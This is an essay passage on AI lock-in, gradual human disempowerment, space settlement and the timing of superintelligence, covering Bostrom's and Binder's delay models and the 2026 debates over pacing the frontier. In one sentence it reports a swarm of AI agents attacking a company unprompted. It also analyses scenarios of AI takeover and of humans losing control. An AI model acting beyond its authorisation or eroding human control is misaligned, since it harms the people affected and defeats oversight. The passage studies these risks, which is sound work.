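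Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell to foreign armies, the deaths of leaders, rebellions, and inventions that favoured new values, as printing helped Protestantism. A world government with immortal rulers and machine soldiers would not face the first three, and the last would stop once there was nothing important left to invent. This makes past failures weak evidence against future lock-in, without providing evidence for it. No such state has existed, and one might fail from something that no earlier regime survived long enough to encounter.

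Success stories are also hard to interpret. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries, and MacAskill suggests they could shape the very long run if the United States leads the transition to superintelligence. But liberal values also spread in countries with quite different constitutions. To show that an early choice made a lasting difference, historians would need to know what would have happened without it, which they can't observe.

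### Are we living at the most influential time?

Even if lock-in is possible, it would be a striking coincidence for it to happen in our lifetimes. MacAskill (2020) turned this suspicion into an argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He measures a period's influence by how much good, in expectation, someone could do by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He rejects the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars.

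MacAskill begins with how unlikely it is, before considering any evidence, that we are among the most influential people ever. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favoured the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial with an ordinary significant result provides a factor of about three, and the arguments about AI are informal. When reasoning leads to such an improbable conclusion, MacAskill thinks a mistake in the reasoning is more likely, just as we should suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order was never shuffled.

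He adds that people easily overrate their own time. In the third century BC, the minister Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The Qin dynasty collapsed about 15 years after it unified China, but emperors ruled there for most of the next 2,100 years. Li Si may have been more wrong about who would benefit than about how important the moment was.

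MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence over the long-run future has been rising. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and accepted slavery and torture, so he would have done more good by passing his money on to us than by spending it on his own idea of a better future. Our descendants will probably know more than we do, and money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. MacAskill concludes that altruists should usually invest and let later generations decide how to spend the money.

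Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes an enormous future population, although many people think our time is special because there may not be one. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of this generation are the last, each of them has a prior chance of at least one in 77,000 of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is still low, but the choice of a million is arbitrary. A more relevant question for the pivotal-transition account is whether this generation is the most influential from now on. If there is a 10% chance that it is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential. MacAskill could reply that the 10% estimate comes from the kind of reasoning he distrusts.

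Influence also may not have risen over time as clearly as it seems. People in 1600 helped to shape everything that followed, including our values and opportunities, so it is odd to say they had less influence than we do. MacAskill can say so because he excludes investment from his measure of influence, including time spent recruiting future altruists. But he seems to count shaping values through a religious institution as direct spending, and Mogensen finds no clear principle behind the distinction.

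Ord proposed a prior that makes early people more likely to be influential. MacAskill rejects it, partly because it implies that the most influential people were very probably in the past, but he accepts that living on one planet during unusually fast growth makes our time special. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, which is much less specific than the next few decades.

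Under MacAskill's definition, a hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to determine the course of history, but who couldn't have known it, would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential. Likewise, the coming decades might fix the long-run future without anyone understanding events well enough to steer them.

In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky roughly estimates that if AI that automates science arrives this century, there is at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for humans and at least a 25% chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. The second claim depends on lock-in, and he calls his treatment of that subject "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*.

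By 2025 MacAskill had come to emphasise how much might soon be settled. His paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* takes its name from the way an outcome can depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. In it, he estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is consistent with his earlier paper, since about two-thirds of the variance would remain after this century, but it does imply that early events could have substantial lasting effects.

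He also argues against the view that only extinction and AI takeover have such lasting effects. Machines that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who considers takeover bad for the long run must think that one lasting civilisation can be worse than another. That makes it hard to insist that nobody can say whether the long run would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

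### Losing influence without a decisive event

The lock-in scenarios discussed so far involve somebody who wants to make an order last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any person or machine planning it. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them, and competitive machine alternatives would remove that dependence. For example, a government funded by income tax loses revenue when its workers fall ill or leave, so it has a reason to look after them. If nearly all its revenue came from automated companies, that reason would disappear.

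The same thing could happen in culture, as machines produce more of what people read and watch, and in politics, as machines take over administration. Kulveit et al. argue that these changes could reinforce one another, because economic power shapes opinion and policy, which shape the economy. For example, a company with few employees could pay for campaigns in favour of further automation. Solving the alignment problem might not help, because these changes could happen even if each company's AI did exactly what the company wanted.

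*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process. Managers hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and business then moves so fast that only more AI can keep up. Eventually nobody can remove the AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over again. If people gave up 5% of their remaining decisions each year, half would be gone after 14 years and nine-tenths after 45, though no single year would look decisive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

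People's share of influence can shrink without leaving them worse off overall. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 5%, they would control five times as much as before. They might be happy with that, but they would depend on whoever controlled the other 95%.

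Delegation becomes lock-in only if people can't undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A country whose officials follow AI advice every day does not meet the second condition if voters can still replace the officials and switch off the system.

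By this test, Kulveit and colleagues mostly lengthen the decisive period rather than refute the pivotal-transition account. People could still keep their influence at one time and not at a later one, but the two might be fifty years apart, and nobody might notice when the chance had gone. Their argument does count against versions of the account in which one project or machine gains a decisive strategic advantage. It would refute the account altogether only if the process took centuries or stayed reversible throughout.

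*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could bring governments to power that restrict AI, or cause unrest that halts the construction of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues need reasons to think such reactions would fail, and one possible reason is the fear of falling behind foreign competitors. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment also lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory, because a decline in human influence too subtle to detect looks the same as no decline.

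### First claims in space

Space settlement could make a temporary lead permanent before anyone leaves the solar system, because nearly all of the Sun's energy is still unclaimed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

MacAskill points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, their first distribution among owners could last indefinitely. A rule of first come, first served would favour whoever had the most launchers when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Either would preserve one decade's balance of power for billions of years. Owners could later trade or give away their stars, but they would start from that first distribution. Like Ćirković's case against interstellar war, this argument is weaker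 if attackers can destroy what they can't conquer.

The speed of light makes central control much harder. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a government on one side would learn of a rebellion on the other 100,000 years late, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. Settlers could still share values even though no government could rule them by command. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that every expedition could carry an exact copy of the founders' goals and rules for settling any differences when two branches met again.

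That plan depends on one institution controlling every departure. If rival groups leave separately, the fastest will claim the most space. A group that expands 20% faster in every direction reaches about 73% more volume in the same time, so settlement would favour groups that put speed first, whatever their other values. This outcome would also be a kind of lock-in, because once independent groups had spread far enough in different directions, nobody could ever bring them under a common agreement.

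### Would different starting points lead to the same values?

Early conditions would matter much less if thoughtful people always reached the same values in the end. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is possible. If careful reasoning reveals moral truths, every institution that takes philosophy seriously might arrive at similar goals, and only those that refused to investigate could keep different ones.

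Moral change since 1600 offers some support, since people in many countries have come to reject slavery and torture. But we judge that change by the values it produced, and almost any history would look like progress to people whose values it had shaped. Societies also copy and conquer one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion independently.

Convergence also requires powerful people to keep an open mind, and a dictator never has to answer an opponent's arguments. MacAskill worries that people who can edit their own minds might make their convictions unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party. Parents or governments that design the next generation might also give it their own opinions, which would stop younger people from abandoning their elders' mistakes. If Europeans had been able to do this in 1600, their descendants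 might still be burning witches and believe they were right to do so.

According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target and that humanity may well miss it. Even if people agreed on everything except whether digital minds are conscious, for example, they might lose most of the future's potential value by getting that one question wrong.

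Groups that never agree could still compromise. If one mainly wants to preserve Earth as it is, and another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere, the first could have Earth and the second nearly all the stars. Each would get almost everything it wants, but only if both still had enough power to bargain when the stars were divided.

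## What each account says about how fast to build AI

If decisions made around the arrival of superintelligence could last for millions of years, it seems sensible to make them slowly. But about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with good goals might save many of them. The right speed therefore depends partly on whose lives count, which people can disagree about even if they agree about what superintelligence would do.

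### One percentage point against ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though he estimates that each century of delay in settling space would lose a vast number of future lives. If civilisation would last a billion years after getting through its early dangers, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would gain at least as much. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in 100 million.

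Delay isn't always safer, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such background dangers against the danger of launching superintelligence. Waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of survival by more than a year of background danger lowers it. For example, suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. The best time to launch is then about 29 years from now, when the launch risk is just under 1%.

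Binder was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, someone who would wait at a 30% risk could decide to launch if a technique cut it to 10%.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when to build superintelligence on a person-affecting view, which holds that people now alive matter most. These people will age and die while they wait for it. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because a patient who refuses the surgery will die of the condition anyway.

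In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

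This is true for any x below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's formula for the best time to wait, in years, is:

Wait = (1 ÷ s) × ln[p × (m + s) ÷ (m − n)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m and n are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, launching now is best. The table shows the formula's results for several values.

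| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

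Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. Fast work is soon finished, and if the work is extremely slow, most people would die before it helped them. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months if only people now alive count, and 29 years if all future lives count. At the model's death rate, just over half of the people now alive would be dead by then.

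Bostrom then adds that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, which suggests that they value extra years less when they already have many. This favors longer waits, as does caring less about the distant future. A much better quality of life after the launch favors shorter waits. None of these considerations overturns the general pattern.

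However, the model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come towards the end of that time, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With realistic death rates, the eight-month wait in the example becomes roughly a decade.

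The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, because a heart patient risks only her own life, while an AI company would be risking everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ too. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, but her healthy granddaughter could wait decades for a safer one. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain.

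In a forum discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, which favors moving faster, and that concern for the world's survival belongs in a separate analysis. He added that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. In his preface to the online version, he warns that he has left out other factors that matter to the choice. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fits the paper's simplest model, but under the later ones a pause is often best.

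In those later models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing about it, and use it to help with their research. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems, so waiting longer would help less. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years.

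An early pause might be wasted and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. A ban could also push research into secret or military projects, or let computing power accumulate until somebody used it all at once. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, though that lead may be only a few months. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) took from Bostrom's paper that slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential". By the summer, he was publicly asking for the means to slow down.

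### From open letters to a six-week delay

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. *Pacing the Frontier*, a more limited letter published in July 2026, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It asks only for the ability to slow down, so someone who thinks it is too early to slow down could still sign it. The letter at first had 1,171 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, as did Clark and Dario Amodei. A later copy has 1,386 signatories and a comment from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the plan works only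 if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, because AI was speeding up its own development and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can teach researchers far more, so he believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for a late pause, except that Amodei thinks the time to slow down has already come.

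Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, agreeing on common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

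President Trump refused to slow AI development, and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it. His administration instead signed a voluntary accord with six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed in December to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These measures may make AI safer, but they don't limit how fast it is developed.

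Amodei described Anthropic's own measures in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, although smaller research projects continued.

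The earlier calculations suggest that a six-week delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of everyone dying only slightly. About seven million people die in six weeks, or less than 0.1% of those now alive. Even if the delay postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, and superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would still raise average life expectancy if it cut the risk of everyone dying by about 0.1 percentage points. If a billion years of future lives also count, a cut of one in nine billion would be enough. Other companies kept working, however, so Anthropic's delay may hardly affect when superintelligence arrives.

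Amodei also wants a law to limit how fast AI can improve itself, by making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. Such a rule would matter most in an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes 23 days. That would be impossible if each doubling depended on a new model and companies had to wait 60 days to use it.

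OpenAI replied the same day. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for a flexible limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards for one level before moving to the next. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman didn't specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

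### Disagreement among people who expect a decisive period

Supporters of the pivotal-transition account have the clearest reason to slow down, but they disagree about how much. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He thinks America should resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

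Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one more year of work, a domestic slowdown could be enough, but if it needs ten, even a large lead over other countries would run out.

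Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a modest slowdown without China's agreement, but not one lasting many years, as Lifland wants.

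### Waiting for interfaces or for better successors

Supporters of merger can argue for building AI either slowly or quickly. If brain interfaces need 30 years and superintelligence needs five, slowing AI would give people a chance to merge with it before it surpassed them. But the delay would have to last 25 years, and at today's rate more than 1.5 billion people would die in that time. People who hope to live long enough to merge, especially older people, may prefer to use AI to develop interfaces faster. OpenAI's research partnership with Merge Labs takes this approach.

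A middle course is to speed up AI for neuroscience while holding back the most general systems. This is hard to do if the most general models are also the best at neuroscience. Merger supporters may also distrust measures to slow AI. Dean Ball suggests in his Hyperdimensional essay that if a model were in direct contact with a person's brain, regulating it might seem more like regulating thought than regulating aeroplanes. But people also have more reason to want strict safety rules for a machine that can directly affect their brains.

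Supporters of succession have a reason to hurry if they think almost any machine civilisation would be an improvement, as the effective accelerationists come close to doing. Faggella's standard of a worthy successor is a reason to go slower. If the handover is permanent, a few decades spent finding out how to build such a successor are a trivial delay. Bostrom's 2003 calculation applies here with little change, and implies that a slightly better chance of a good successor that lasts a billion years is worth far more than an early start.

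### Interests on both sides

Many people's views on how fast to build AI match their commercial interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for new models, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News. Musk supports Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, rents data-centre capacity from him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A general slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead and save it money, since each new generation of models costs more to train.

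Interests sometimes conflict, though. In September Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given worries about safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic went public in November and warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, but an index was adding them at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

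A 20% risk would be no smaller if Amodei profited from warning about it, but his interests make it more important to check what Anthropic has actually done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days. The article accepts that some delay probably happened, because the prospectus had already mentioned one in October and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The evaluators Amodei has promised to admit could check the rest, provided Anthropic lets them publish their findings.
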